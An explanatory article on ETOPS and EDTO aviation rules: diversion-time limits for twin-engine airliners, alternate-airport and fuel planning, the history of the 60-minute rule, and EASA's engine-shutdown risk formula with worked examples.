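# ETOPS diversion-time limits and alternate-airport rules in aviation

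## What do the diversion-time and alternate-airport rules require?

ETOPS, short for extended operations, refers to airline flights that go farther from a usable airport than a basic limit allows. For a twin-engine airliner under US rules, that limit is 60 minutes of flying with one engine shut down. An airline needs permission to fly farther out, and the permission sets a larger limit, such as 120 or 180 minutes, or in a few cases more than 300. Separate rules govern how much fuel airlines must load and when they must name a second airport in case the destination closes. These rules apply to short flights over land as well as ocean crossings.

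Three bodies write most of these rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for its member states. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US airlines, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does similar work for the EU. Most of their requirements concern flight planning. Before an airliner leaves, the airline must show that the plane will still be able to land safely somewhere else if the crew cannot complete the flight.

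A twin-engine jet such as the Airbus A330 flying nonstop from Los Angeles to Tahiti must cover about 3,570 nautical miles (6,600 km) by the shortest route, almost all of it over the open Pacific.

### Flying on one engine

Airliners cruise high because thin air creates little drag. Thin air also reduces engine power, so if one of the two engines stops, the other cannot hold the aircraft at that height and speed. The pilots set the working engine to the highest power it can sustain and let the aircraft sink gradually, a descent called driftdown, until it reaches denser air where one engine can keep it level. The aircraft flies more slowly at this lower altitude and burns more fuel per mile. It may also have to fly through icing cloud it would normally pass over.

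An engine failure takes away more than thrust, because each engine also drives a generator and hydraulic pumps and supplies air to the cabin. EASA's *AMC 20-6*, the European guidance on ETOPS for twins, therefore counts backups such as an emergency generator or the auxiliary power unit (a small extra turbine, usually in the tail) among the most important systems when flying on one engine.

The one-engine-inoperative cruise speed converts the time limit into a distance. The airline chooses this speed within the aircraft's certified limits, and the regulator approves it. A faster speed increases the permitted distance, but under the same guidance the airline must also use that speed to calculate the fuel needed for single-engine flight, and flying faster on one engine burns more. In an actual engine failure, the captain may fly at a different speed if the situation calls for it.

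### From minutes to miles

EASA cleared the A330-900 for diversions of up to 285 minutes, which AviTrader's *EASA certifies A330neo for “beyond 180 minutes” ETOPS* (2019) equates to around 2,000 nautical miles. That implies an average speed of about 420 knots, compared with a normal cruise speed of roughly 470 knots. The distances below are given at 420 knots and at a slower speed of 380 knots.

| Permitted time | Distance at 420 knots | Distance at 380 knots |
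|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 420 nautical miles (780 km) | 380 nautical miles |
| 120 minutes | 840 nautical miles (1,560 km) | 760 nautical miles |
| 180 minutes | 1,260 nautical miles (2,330 km) | 1,140 nautical miles |

Circles of that radius around every adequate airport make up the airline's area of operation, and the airline may plan routes only within this area. An airport is adequate if its runway and facilities can handle the aircraft, regardless of the weather that day.

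Suppose, for simplicity, that Los Angeles, Hilo in Hawaii and Tahiti are the only adequate airports in the Pacific. With a 60-minute limit, an aircraft leaving Los Angeles cannot fly far from the coast. With a 120-minute limit, it must stay within 840 nautical miles of an adequate airport, and it still cannot get to Hawaii. Los Angeles and Hilo are about 2,120 nautical miles apart, so about 440 nautical miles of the route are out of range of both airports.

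At 180 minutes, the Los Angeles circle overlaps Hilo's, and Hilo's overlaps Tahiti's, so a permitted route exists, but the aircraft has to bend west toward Hawaii. The direct track is inside the Los Angeles circle for the first 1,260 nautical miles and inside the Tahiti circle for the last 1,260. The stretch between them, about 1,050 nautical miles, is outside all three circles because Hilo's falls roughly 80 nautical miles short of the track.

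The length of the detour depends heavily on the speed. At 420 knots the shortest permitted route is only about 30 nautical miles longer than the direct one. At 380 knots the Hilo and Tahiti circles barely overlap, and the detour grows to about 200 nautical miles. Chiles (2007), an operations manager who explained the new US rules for *AeroSafety World*, drew the same route with a 180-minute limit and his own assumptions about speed. His version was 240 nautical miles longer than the direct track, or about half an hour of flying.

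All of these figures assume still air. With a 50-knot headwind, flying the 1,260 nautical miles to the edge of a 180-minute circle would take about 204 minutes on one engine. The FAA's main guidance for airlines, *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), allows the actual diversion to exceed the authorised time so long as the flight stays within its authorised area and meets the separate limits on aircraft systems. For approvals of up to 180 minutes, the authorised time therefore sets a fixed distance that does not change with the day's winds.

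Planners account for wind in the fuel calculation instead. Beyond 180 minutes, they must also use the forecast wind and temperature to check that time-limited systems, especially cargo-hold fire suppression, will outlast the diversion.

### What the plan must guarantee

The circles show only whether an airport is within the diversion-time limit. An aircraft with 150 minutes of fuel could not reach an airport 170 minutes away, and fog could prevent a landing at an airport it did reach.

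The airline must choose specific airports for the day, called ETOPS alternates, each with a good enough forecast for the period when the aircraft might arrive. US airlines list them in the flight release, the document that authorises the departure. Before departure, the forecast must be better than the minimum weather in which a crew may begin an approach, because forecasts made hours ahead can be wrong. Once the flight is under way, the ordinary minimum is enough. If Hilo's forecast is too poor before departure, the planners can't use Hilo's circle on that day's map and must find another airport or route. If conditions at Hilo deteriorate later, Chiles notes, the dispatcher (the airline's flight planner on the ground) or the captain must update the plan, depending on the kind of airline.

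US airlines must also load enough fuel to reach an ETOPS alternate from the worst point on the route after an engine failure, a sudden loss of cabin pressure, or both at once. Loss of pressure matters because it forces the aircraft down to about 10,000 feet, where people can breathe without masks but jet engines burn more fuel than at cruising altitude, even with both running.

A destination alternate is for an aircraft that reaches Tahiti but cannot land there, perhaps because of a storm or a blocked runway, even if nothing is wrong with the aircraft. When the rules call for a destination alternate, the plan must name another airport and include the fuel to get there. Tahiti can also be the last ETOPS alternate on the route, in which case the stricter forecast standard applies to it, but it cannot be its own destination alternate.

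These conditions apply at dispatch, which EASA's guidance defines as the point when the aircraft first moves under its own power in order to take off. A plan that was sound at dispatch can still become unworkable in flight, and the crew then have only the fuel and airports included in the plan.

### Two approvals

Regulators approve aircraft and airlines separately for ETOPS, so an airline needs its own approval even if its aircraft already has one. US law as of August 2026, reproduced in eCFR's *Aircraft Requirements*, requires both approvals for most twins, but a twin that flies ETOPS of 75 minutes or less does not need the aircraft approval.

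The first is type design approval, a finding that a particular combination of airframe and engine is fit for diversions up to a stated length. The manufacturer applies for it to the authority that certifies the aircraft. The second is operational approval, which the airline applies for from its own national authority. According to ICAO's 2014 training course, where the aircraft needs certification, that must come before the airline's approval.

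The diversion limit approved for an aircraft often differs from the limit approved for the airline flying it. EASA cleared the A330-900 for 180 minutes as standard and 285 minutes as an option. An airline approved for 180 minutes must plan within that limit even if its aircraft has the 285-minute option. An airline's approval also cannot exceed what the manufacturer has shown the aircraft can do.

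Regulators examine the airline separately because, as EASA's guidance acknowledges, its maintenance or operating practices may invalidate the findings made when the aircraft type was certified. The FAA's 2008 guidance warned that some ETOPS airlines had experienced engine shutdowns and diversions because they serviced oil and other fluids incorrectly or overlooked high consumption.

Operational approval covers maintenance, training and flight planning. It also requires the airline to follow each aircraft type's configuration, maintenance and procedures (CMP) document, which lists the parts standards, inspections and procedures required for ETOPS.

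### Preventing diversions and protecting them

The FAA sums up the purpose of ETOPS as "preclude and protect," meaning to prevent diversions and make sure any that still occur end safely.

Much of the prevention depends on engine reliability. Regulators set maximum in-flight shutdown rates, which get stricter as the permitted diversion time gets longer. The rest is routine maintenance. Mechanics check the aircraft before an ETOPS flight, traditionally no more than two to four hours ahead, and work out how much oil each engine has been using. Chiles singles out the rule that one technician may not do the same job on both engines, so that someone who misunderstands the job can't make the same mistake on both.

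Protection is needed because maintenance cannot prevent every diversion, such as one for a passenger's heart attack. Whether the cause is a medical emergency or a failed engine, the crew need to know which airports are open, have enough fuel to reach one, and be able to talk to their airline and air traffic control on the way.

The two aims also explain why the FAA wants airlines to plan for diversions of 180 minutes or less where they can, even when their limit is longer. It accepts that a longer diversion may carry more risk. Most approvals beyond 180 minutes for twins cover only a named region. One reason for the FAA's caution is that it did not want generous limits to become an excuse for letting remote airports decay.

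### Who sets the rules, and for which aircraft

ICAO's standards do not bind an airline directly. A member state must either write them into its own rules or formally notify ICAO of a difference. The FAA makes and enforces the US version. In the EU, EASA approves aircraft designs and drafts the operating rules, the European Commission adopts them, and an airline gets its operational approval from its competent authority, usually a national one. Detailed FAA and EASA guidance describes an accepted way to comply with the law, but an airline may propose another.

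ETOPS originally applied only to twin-engine aircraft. The FAA's final rule, *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), extended the requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines when they fly more than 180 minutes from an adequate airport. Extra engines do not help with a cargo fire or a sick passenger, and they do not prevent a loss of cabin pressure. The FAA reported that of 73 losses of pressure in cruise on one manufacturer's aircraft between 1980 and 2000, 33 happened on aircraft with more than two engines. Because these are counts and not rates, they cannot show which kind of aircraft is safer, but they do show that aircraft with more than two engines also needed a diversion airport and enough fuel to reach it at low altitude. Until the 2007 rule, US rules had required these aircraft to carry oxygen for such an emergency but not the extra fuel.

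The rules are still less strict for the larger aircraft. Chiles points out that the FAA exempted them from the special maintenance programme, and that all-cargo aircraft with more than two engines have to meet only the polar rules.

ICAO followed in 2012 with a new name, extended diversion time operations (EDTO). The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) traced in *Extended Diversion Time Operations* (2025) how ICAO based the new standards on the ETOPS ones and extended them to aircraft with more than two engines. ETOPS and EDTO now mean the same thing for practical purposes, but diversion time for three- and four-engine aircraft can be measured differently. The US rule measures the 180 minutes at the aircraft's speed with one engine out. The British proposal, following ICAO's manual, uses the speed with all engines running, so the same 180 minutes covers a greater distance.

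Europe has been slow to apply these rules to the larger aircraft. EASA at first proposed to exempt them from the 180-minute threshold, according to AIN's *EASA Seeks To Make ETOPS Rules Clearer, More Consistent* (2023), but its draft text for a 2026 decision defines an area of operations for them as well as for twins. Britain is also extending its rules to them. In a July 2026 update to its *Extended Diversion Time Operations (EDTO)* (2025), the CAA said it expected the legal instrument later that year and promised airlines 12 months to adapt. Existing ETOPS approvals will stay valid, and aircraft with ETOPS certification will not need a new EDTO certificate.

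## Where did the 60-minute limit come from, and why was it opened to twin-engine jets?

The 60-minute limit dates from 1953, when most airliners had piston engines, and it grew out of older rules about the spacing of landing fields. The FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985) begins its history in 1936, when a US airline seeking approval for a route had to show that there were usable fields at least every 100 miles along it. This meant an aircraft was never more than about 50 miles from a field. The requirement covered every airliner, over land as well as water.

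By 1945 regulators set the limit in minutes instead of miles. According to *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a law lecturer's history of ETOPS, aircraft with two or three engines had to stay within 45 minutes of an adequate airport at normal cruising speed. In 1953 regulators raised the limit to 60 minutes but based it on the slower speed with one engine stopped, so the permitted distance grew proportionally less than the time.

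### Piston engines

In 1952 an aircraft piston engine failed about once every 4,000 hours. At that rate, one of a twin's two engines would fail every 2,000 flight hours on average, and the chance of the other failing within the next hour would be 1 in 4,000. A twin would therefore lose both engines about once every 8 million flight hours (2,000 × 4,000). This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent and that the first failure always happens a full hour from landing, the longest the rule allowed.

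DeSantis applies the figure of one double failure per 8 million flight hours to a fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 2,500 hours a year. The fleet flies 500,000 hours a year, so it would have one double failure every 16 years. It would also have about 250 single-engine failures a year. If the aircraft had been allowed to fly for two hours on one engine, the expected gap between double failures would have dropped to eight years.

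Four-engine airliners had plenty of failures too. Boeing's Stratocruiser flew with an engine shut down so often that people called it "the Boeing trimotor", and one Lockheed Constellation had five engine failures on a single round trip across the North Atlantic. But these aircraft still had three engines after one failed. They could also use smaller engines, which mattered because piston engines became less reliable as they became more powerful.

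The rule cost airlines little at the time. Twins such as the Douglas DC-3 did not have the range for an ocean crossing anyway.

### ICAO's 90 minutes

Also in 1953, ICAO published a recommendation of 90 minutes, counted at cruising speed with all engines running. This was looser than the American limit of an hour on one engine. At the A330 speeds used earlier, 90 minutes at 470 knots covers 705 nautical miles, while an hour on one engine at 420 knots covers only 420. Flying 705 nautical miles on one engine would take about 100 minutes at 420 knots, or 111 minutes at 380 knots. DeSantis puts ICAO's limit at roughly double the American one, which is a little high for these speeds.

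ICAO probably did not intend the 90-minute limit for twins. The recommendation exempted aircraft that could meet certain performance requirements with two engines stopped, which no twin can do, and many took this to mean that twins could fly up to the 90-minute limit. An ICAO official wrote in 1984 that nobody had considered twins when the rule was developed. By then airlines had relied on the limit for years, flying the Airbus A300, the first wide-body twin, across the North Atlantic, the Bay of Bengal and the Indian Ocean from 1976.

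### Three-engine jets and the Caribbean

Jet engines have fewer moving parts than piston engines, and those parts rotate smoothly instead of moving back and forth. They also did not become less reliable as they became more powerful. In 1958 the FAA required airlines to overhaul them at least every 1,000 hours; by 1968 the interval was 8,000 hours.

The FAA first loosened the 60-minute rule for three-engine jets. It proposed the change in 1963, shortly before the Boeing 727 entered service. It reasoned partly that jets were dependable, and partly that a three-engine jet still has two engines after one fails and can keep flying if it loses another. The new rule let these jets operate up to 90 minutes from an adequate airport on the same terms as four-engine aircraft, and farther if they met the same climb requirements with two engines stopped. The 60-minute limit still applied to three-engine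 piston aircraft and to all twins, including jets.

Eastern Air Lines ran into that limit when it agreed to buy A300s. In 1977 its president, Frank Borman, asked the FAA for at least 75 minutes and pointed out that ICAO recommended 90. The FAA agreed to 75 minutes, but only for the Caribbean. Eastern could then fly A300s from New York to San Juan, and Air Florida got similar permission to fly Boeing 737s to Port-au-Prince.

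The FAA could allow this under the existing rule, which let it approve exceptions based on the terrain, the kind of operation and the aircraft's performance. An exception was easy to justify in the western Atlantic and Caribbean, which had many airports, mostly mild and stable weather, and reliable communications, navigation and air traffic control. The FAA also examined the aircraft and airlines before granting permission. In 2003 the FAA wrote that it had not considered these to be ETOPS flights, but in 2007 it described them as 75-minute ETOPS.

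### Boeing's case

The North Atlantic has far fewer airports than the Caribbean and worse weather, but it was where airlines most wanted to use the Boeing 767, a long-range twin that entered service in 1982. DeSantis cites estimates that a flight from St. Louis to Paris cost $56,000 on a 747 seating 370 passengers and $30,000 on a 767 seating 190. The 767 therefore cost slightly more per seat, about $158 compared with $151, but an airline could make money with it on a route with half as many travellers.

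Boeing approached the FAA about the rule in 1980. Lynn Helms, who became head of the agency the following year, told Boeing vice-president Richard Taylor that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twins fly long routes over water.

In late 1983, Taylor argued to the Royal Aeronautical Society in London that engines had become far more reliable in the thirty years since the rule was written, and that two independent failures on the same flight were now extremely unlikely. A third or fourth engine helps only in that case, not when an aircraft runs out of fuel, as an Air Canada 767 had that July. Taylor added that the part of a flight more than an hour from an airport is always in cruise, statistically the safest phase, and that twins were already making such flights under foreign rules. US military aircraft and private business jets, which were exempt from the 60-minute rule, had also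 done so without trouble.

Some of this evidence was weak. Australian Aviation's *ETOPS Comes of Age* describes the foreign flights under ICAO's guidance as a very small percentage of all twin-engine flying. If a double engine failure is expected once in many millions of hours, a few years of these flights would probably include none, even if the risk were several times higher than Taylor thought.

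The argument also depended on engine failures being independent. In August 1983, a United Airlines crew descending through thunderstorms shut down both engines of their 767 because they were overheating. The plane lost about 4,900 feet before the crew restarted them. The cause was coking, a build-up of carbon, in the engines' nozzles. Multiplying the odds of two separate failures does not show how often a shared problem like this will affect both engines. Adding engines might not have solved the problem, since a third engine of the same design could have overheated too.

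### Helms's objection

Helms told a conference in 1983 that engine reliability was not the chief issue. He was less worried about the second engine failing than about how much it would have to do. If one engine broke apart violently enough to damage the aircraft, and the aircraft then had to descend to between 7,000 and 21,000 feet, where icing is worst, the remaining engine would have to keep it flying while also powering the electrical and hydraulic systems and the de-icing equipment. Helms thought even 60 minutes might be too long.

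This objection was harder for Boeing to answer with shutdown statistics, because it applied even if the second engine never failed. A typical four-engine airliner that loses one engine still has generators on the other three, while a twin has only one engine-driven generator left.

Taylor proposed giving the aircraft backup sources of hydraulic and electrical power, ice protection that would work with one engine, and cargo-fire suppression that would last for the whole diversion. Equipment designed to contain a fire for one hour could run out halfway through a two-hour diversion. He also proposed replacing some parts at fixed intervals, before they showed signs of failing. By mid-1984 Boeing was flight-testing a 767 with a fourth generator, driven by a hydraulic motor, in addition to one on each engine and one on the auxiliary power unit. If an engine stopped, three generators would remain.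 DeSantis reports that this gave the 767 as much electrical redundancy as the three-engine airliners already crossing oceans.

Boeing formally asked for a rule change in late 1983, and Helms left the FAA in January 1984. By then he had reportedly changed his mind, persuaded by the extra electrical power and the fire suppression. Taylor's own case had also come to focus on systems. In *Extended Range Operation of Twin-Engine Commercial Airplanes*, Taylor (1985) listed the key technical issues as engine reliability and whether the engines and other systems could keep working safely throughout a diversion.

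### Pilots and a rival manufacturer

A representative of the British Air Line Pilots Association objected on principle. He argued that after one engine failed, a twin would be making a single-engine passenger flight over water, which regulators did not permit even over land. He thought the statistics could not overcome this objection. Being left with one engine after a rare failure is obviously different from taking off with one, but he was right that the airline would be planning for single-engine flight after a failure to last much longer than before.

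Pilots' unions accepted these flights under some conditions. In 1983, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations adopted a policy close to Boeing's proposal. It called for proven engines and for essential systems that would keep working after an engine failure. It also covered things outside the aircraft, such as communications, weather information and search and rescue. Unlike Boeing, the pilots wanted the same requirements for aircraft with three or four engines, which the FAA did not adopt until 2007.

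Pilots remained suspicious of the numbers. *Twin-engine Transport Extended Range Operations* (1985), a review from the pilot's point of view, promised a "real-world look" at computer-generated statistics about rare events and at advertised equipment reliability.

McDonnell Douglas, which built the three-engine DC-10 and had no long-range twin to sell, called extended operations a "totally new risk" that the industry had limited means of offsetting. It argued that no economic gain could balance the consequences of raising the limit too soon. The company had a commercial reason to favor the old rule, just as Boeing had one to favor changing it. Its argument also left open what evidence would be enough, and requiring experience beyond 60 minutes before allowing such flights would make that experience impossible to get.

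### The ICAO study group

ICAO had set up its own study group in 1982. The group soon concluded that the 90-minute limit was guidance "without any rationale to back it up" and recommended cutting the limit for twins to 60 minutes. Airlines and manufacturers objected strongly. Airbus pointed out that its aircraft had been flying safely under the 90-minute limit. A meeting in October 1983 ended without agreement.

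The group's eventual answer was to keep 60 minutes on one engine as the point where extra requirements begin, and to let twins go farther if they met four conditions:

- The aircraft had specific certification for ETOPS, taking into account the reliability of its systems and the possibility of long periods on one engine.
- Its engines were reliable enough to make the risk of a double failure from independent causes acceptably low.
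- The flight met special dispatch requirements.
- The airline had specific permission from its own country.

Simpson and Ausrotas (1987) recount in *A review of extended-range operations by transport aircraft* that ICAO amended its international standards in 1986 to include guidance on ETOPS. The new approach opened routes that US airlines had not been able to fly, but it imposed conditions on flights that airlines using the 90-minute guidance were already making.

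### What the FAA required for 120 minutes

The FAA circulated a first draft of its criteria in July 1984 and published a revised version for comment early the next year. According to *Safety Topics* (1985), a notice in an aerospace engineering journal, the aim was to make ocean flights by twins at least as safe as those by three- and four-engine jets. The final version, Advisory Circular 120-42, came out on 6 June 1985. It left the 60-minute rule in place and explained how an airline could get an exception to it.

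An approved twin could fly up to 120 minutes from an adequate airport, at one-engine speed in still air. At least half of each stretch beyond the 60-minute limit had to be less than 90 minutes from such an airport. At the A330's speeds, the 120-minute limit allowed a somewhat greater distance than ICAO's old guidance. An airline with an especially good record could get 15 percent more time, or 138 minutes, to reach an airport with suitable weather. Its twins still had to stay within 120 minutes of an adequate airport, so the extra time helped mainly when the nearest airport was fogged in.

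Much of the circular dealt with the problem Helms had raised. The FAA warned that failures of other systems could be a bigger problem than engine failures. It wanted at least three independent sources of electrical power, each able to run the essential equipment alone. Fire suppression had to last for the longest diversion plus 15 minutes of holding, an approach and a landing.

For the engines, the FAA set a target of no more than one double failure from independent causes in 100 million hours. The 200-aircraft fleet of 1952 would have taken 200 years to fly that long. No one could test the target directly. Before assessing an engine on a particular aircraft, the FAA normally wanted 250,000 engine-hours of service from the world fleet. On a twin, that is 125,000 flight hours, or 1/800 of the 100 million hours in the target.

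The FAA therefore had to estimate the risk from single failures. Its specialists would review each significant failure, check that the problem had a fix, and use statistics to support their judgement. This is a reasonable way to find recurring faults, but it gives less protection against a shared cause of failure that has not appeared yet. The numerical target covered only independent failures.

The airline normally needed 12 months' experience with the same aircraft and engines. It also had to make a flight with FAA staff watching and show that its crew could cope with losing one engine and all engine-driven electrical power, unless the FAA had already seen this in a simulator.

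### TWA Flight 810

On 1 February 1985, before the final circular was issued, TWA flew a modified 767 from Boston to Paris under the draft criteria, with a 75-minute limit. DeSantis calls this flight, Flight 810, the first revenue flight under ETOPS rules, though 767s had already made long overwater flights. Air Canada had started flying them from Toronto to Bermuda in December 1983, also with a 75-minute limit, and El Al had flown one across the Atlantic from Montreal to Tel Aviv in March 1984 while staying within the 60-minute limit.

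Eleven FAA representatives flew on Flight 810 to watch the engine readings, and a data link sent engine data to the ground. As the aircraft approached Ireland, another pilot asked over the radio whether both engines were still running. The passengers seem to have been less concerned. A TWA spokesman told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch that most of them reacted with a yawn when told they were on a twin-engine jet, although one student wrote on a postcard that he or she had enough troubles already.

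The 767 burned about 10,000 pounds of fuel an hour, compared with 17,000 for the larger three-engine Lockheed L-1011 that usually flew the route. Most of that saving came from the smaller aircraft having fewer engines and less size, not from the new limit. El Al had already shown that a 767 could cross the Atlantic within the old one. The extra 15 minutes shortened TWA's route by only 76 nautical miles. The flight still had to head toward Greenland before turning for Ireland, and it took 20 to 30 minutes longer than the direct route.

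## How is the permitted diversion time calculated from engine failure rates?

The FAA's 1985 target of one independent double engine failure in 100 million hours is too low to check by counting such failures, so regulators estimate the risk from single-engine shutdowns. They also work backwards from a tolerable risk and a diversion time to find the highest shutdown rate an engine may have.

EASA's version of the calculation is in Appendix 1 of AMC 20-6, which the agency revised in *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Aeroplanes ETOPS Certification and Operation* (2010) to cover diversions longer than 180 minutes. Like other regulators, EASA states shutdown rates per 1,000 engine-hours. A rate of 0.01 means one shutdown in 100,000 engine-hours, which a twin-engine aircraft accumulates in 50,000 flight hours.

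### The safety target

EASA starts from the accident record, in which jet aircraft had about 0.3 fatal accidents per million flying hours from all causes. The same figure appears in the CAA's *Extended Range Twin Operations (ETOPS)* (2002), a reissue of British guidance from 1990, which took it from a review of six years of accidents. Both regulators reasoned that twins on long routes should be at least as safe as comparable aircraft, so they made 0.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour the overall target for ETOPS.

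They then divided that total among the possible causes of an accident and allotted one hundredth of it, or 0.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, to complete loss of thrust from independent causes. This limit equals one such accident in about 330 million hours and is roughly three times as strict as the FAA's 1985 target.

EASA doesn't derive the figure of one hundredth; it only calls the proportions "previously considered appropriate". Because the calculated risk depends on the square of the shutdown rate, doubling the proportion to one fiftieth would have raised the permitted shutdown rate by only about 40 percent.

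For diversions longer than 180 minutes, EASA tightened the target to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion, a level termed "extremely improbable" in aircraft certification. EASA explains that the older target reflected engines that failed more often than modern ones do. Twins on 180-minute approvals were already safer than their target required, and EASA wanted flights with longer diversions to match the safety those twins had achieved.

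### The formula

EASA estimates the risk for a twin as follows:

p = 2 × [Cr × (T − t)] × [Mr × t] / T

- p is the probability, per flight hour, that both engines fail independently.
- 2 is there because either engine could fail first.
- Cr is the shutdown rate of each engine in normal cruise.
- Mr is the shutdown rate of the surviving engine at maximum continuous thrust, the highest power it can sustain.
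- T is the planned length of the flight in hours.
- t is the time in hours from the first failure to a safe landing.

The first bracket, multiplied by 2, is the chance that one engine stops during T − t hours of cruise. The second bracket is the chance that the other engine stops before the aircraft lands. Multiplying these two chances gives the risk for the whole flight, and dividing that risk by T gives the risk per hour.

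EASA does not explain why the formula has T − t instead of the full flight time T. A possible reason is that an aircraft takes off from one airport and lands at another, so it cannot be t hours from an airport the whole way. Suppose the time to the nearest airport rises steadily from zero to t over the first t hours, stays there for the middle of the flight, and falls back to zero over the last t hours. The average time to the nearest airport is then t × (T − t) / T, which is the expression in the formula. Most real routes pass closer to airports than this, so the formula overstates their risk.

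EASA assumes that the surviving engine is four times as likely to stop in any given hour as an engine in normal cruise, because it has to run at higher thrust. The factor of four is based on ten years of data on large jet engines that manufacturers gave regulators. The data showed a cruise shutdown rate of about half the overall rate, which is higher because it includes take-off and climb. From the same fleets, the manufacturers estimated that the rate at maximum continuous thrust was about twice the overall rate, or about four times the cruise rate.

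These data are now old, probably mostly from the 1990s. The manufacturers presented them to European and American working groups, and documents in the FAA's *Extended Range Operations with two-Engine Aircraft* show that the American group started work in 2000 and reported in 2002.

If r is the overall shutdown rate, Cr is r/2 and Mr is 2r. The formula then simplifies to:

p = 2 × r² × t × (T − t) / T

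### The official example, and some variations

In EASA's example, an engine fails 10 hours into a 20-hour flight, and landing is another 10 hours away. The overall shutdown rate is 0.01, so the cruise rate is 0.005 and the surviving engine's rate is 0.02.

1. The chance that one of the two engines stops is 2 × 0.000005 × 10, or 1 in 10,000.
2. The chance that the other engine then stops within 10 hours is 0.00002 × 10, or 1 in 5,000.
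3. The chance of both is 1 in 50 million flights.
4. Dividing by 20 hours gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, exactly the target.

EASA deliberately chose an extreme case. No airliner has a 10-hour diversion limit, so an engine that meets the target in this case will also meet it on any shorter diversion during the same flight.

The risk is proportional to the square of the shutdown rate, because the rate is multiplied in once for each engine. Doubling the rate to 0.02 makes the risk on this flight four times as high, 4 × 10⁻⁹, and halving it to 0.005 cuts the risk to a quarter, 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

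Diversion time affects the risk less. Cutting it from 10 hours to 5 lowers the risk only to 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and cutting it to 3 hours lowers the risk to 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. On a flight much longer than the diversion, risk rises almost in proportion to diversion time. As the limit approaches half the flight, risk levels off because fewer points on the route are that far from both ends. The formula shows risk falling again beyond half the flight, which has no practical meaning because the crew could always turn back or carry on.

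Halving the shutdown rate therefore allows a diversion at least four times as long for the same calculated risk. The multiple is exactly four if the flight lengthens in proportion to the diversion, and more than four if the flight stays the same length. On a 20-hour flight, for example, halving the rate could raise the diversion time from 60 minutes to 306, about five times as long.

The piston engines of 1952 failed once in 4,000 hours, a rate of 0.25 per 1,000 hours. A rate of 0.01 is 25 times lower, so the calculated risk for the same flight and diversion is 625 (25²) times lower. This reduction is the main reason regulators could raise the diversion-time limit so much.

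### The European curve and the American thresholds

EASA publishes the permitted shutdown rates as two curves, one for each target. It drew the curve for diversions of up to 180 minutes with an ICAO expression from 1984, on a scale from 0.04 down to 0.02. The third column below uses the newer formula for both targets and assumes a 20-hour flight, so its values only approximate EASA's. The last column gives the FAA's thresholds.

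| Diversion time | European target per flight hour | Permitted rate from the formula | FAA threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.033 | 0.05 |
| 120 minutes | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.029 | 0.05 |
| 180 minutes | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.024 | 0.02 |
| 240 minutes | 10⁻⁹ | 0.013 | 0.01 |
| 330 minutes | 10⁻⁹ | 0.011 | 0.01 |
| 600 minutes | 10⁻⁹ | 0.010 | 0.01 |

The permitted engine failure rate drops most at 180 minutes, where the target changes. Just past that point it falls from 0.024 to 0.014, although the diversion is hardly any longer. It then falls only to 0.010 by 10 hours.

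EASA has since revised AMC 20-6 again, but *AMC-20 Amendment 21* changed only the wording of this part. The formula, the worked example and both targets stayed the same.

The FAA uses stepped thresholds instead of a curve. Its current rule compares them with a 12-month rolling average for the world fleet of each airframe and engine combination, according to the August 2026 text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix K to Part 25*. ICAO also uses 0.01 for diversions longer than 180 minutes.

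The 0.05 threshold for 120 minutes gives a risk of 9 × 10⁻⁹ on a 20-hour flight. That is three times the European target, though just within the one in 100 million hours that the FAA had set in 1985. But 0.05 is only a starting point. Unless the rate is already 0.02 or lower, the manufacturer has to list fixes that would bring it down to 0.02. At that rate the risk is 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, less than half the European target. At 180 minutes and beyond, the FAA's thresholds are somewhat stricter than the formula requires, until 10 hours, where they match it.

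Steps are easier to administer, but engines with failure rates of 0.021 and 0.019 can get very different limits. A curve avoids this because a small change in reliability produces only a small change in permitted time. Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, EASA's predecessor, permitted a curve in guidance from 1995 but conceded that steps such as 90 and 120 minutes might be necessary in practice. *Extended Range Operations with Two-Engined Aeroplanes* (Ebel, 1999) reprints that guidance, which lists the choice between a curve and steps first among the engine-reliability topics still to be settled with the FAA.

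### Observed rates and predicted rates

The rate that regulators compare with the target may differ from the fleet's actual rate. EASA examines each significant failure, estimates how much the proposed fixes will help, and uses the predicted rate to set the maximum diversion time. The US rule also lets a manufacturer meet the target through new maintenance or design requirements, if it has shown that they would work.

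Allowing for fixes makes sense, since it would be odd to count shutdowns from a fault that the engine's maker has removed, but it relies heavily on judgement. If an engine has a rate of 0.03 and regulators accept that fixes will prevent a third of its shutdowns, the calculated risk falls by more than half, possibly before the modified engines have flown much.

Under the US rule, the manufacturer must normally have an effective fix for every in-flight engine shutdown. It does not need one if it cannot find the cause, if no fix is technically feasible, or if the fleet's shutdown rate is already at or below 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours for approvals up to 180 minutes, or 0.01 for longer approvals.

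### Are the thresholds out of date?

In *Amendment to the Engine Monitoring Standards for Extended Diversion Time Operations (EDTO)* (2019), China asked ICAO's assembly to have the failure-rate limits analysed and to amend the international standards if the results justified it. China's own aviation regulator was planning limits ten times stricter. China argued that the FAA had based its recommended rates in 1988 on US airlines' results over the previous decade, and that engines had improved greatly since then. The failure rate of General Electric's CF6 engines worldwide had fallen from 0.025 in 1989 to 0.005, and that of CFM56 engines from 0.008 in 1999 to 0.002.

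China's aviation regulator listed the existing engine failure rate limits as 0.05 for 120 minutes, 0.03 for 180 minutes and 0.02 beyond that. The last two are higher than the FAA's thresholds for approving aircraft because the regulator drew partly on a US rule for airlines. It planned new limits of 0.005, 0.003 and 0.002.

To show how loose the limits were, China imagined a fleet of 100 twins flying 10 hours a day. At a rate of 0.05, the fleet could have 36 shutdowns a year and still qualify for 120-minute flights. But by EASA's formula, if each aircraft makes one 10-hour flight a day, one of the aircraft would lose both engines to independent failures about once every 340 years.

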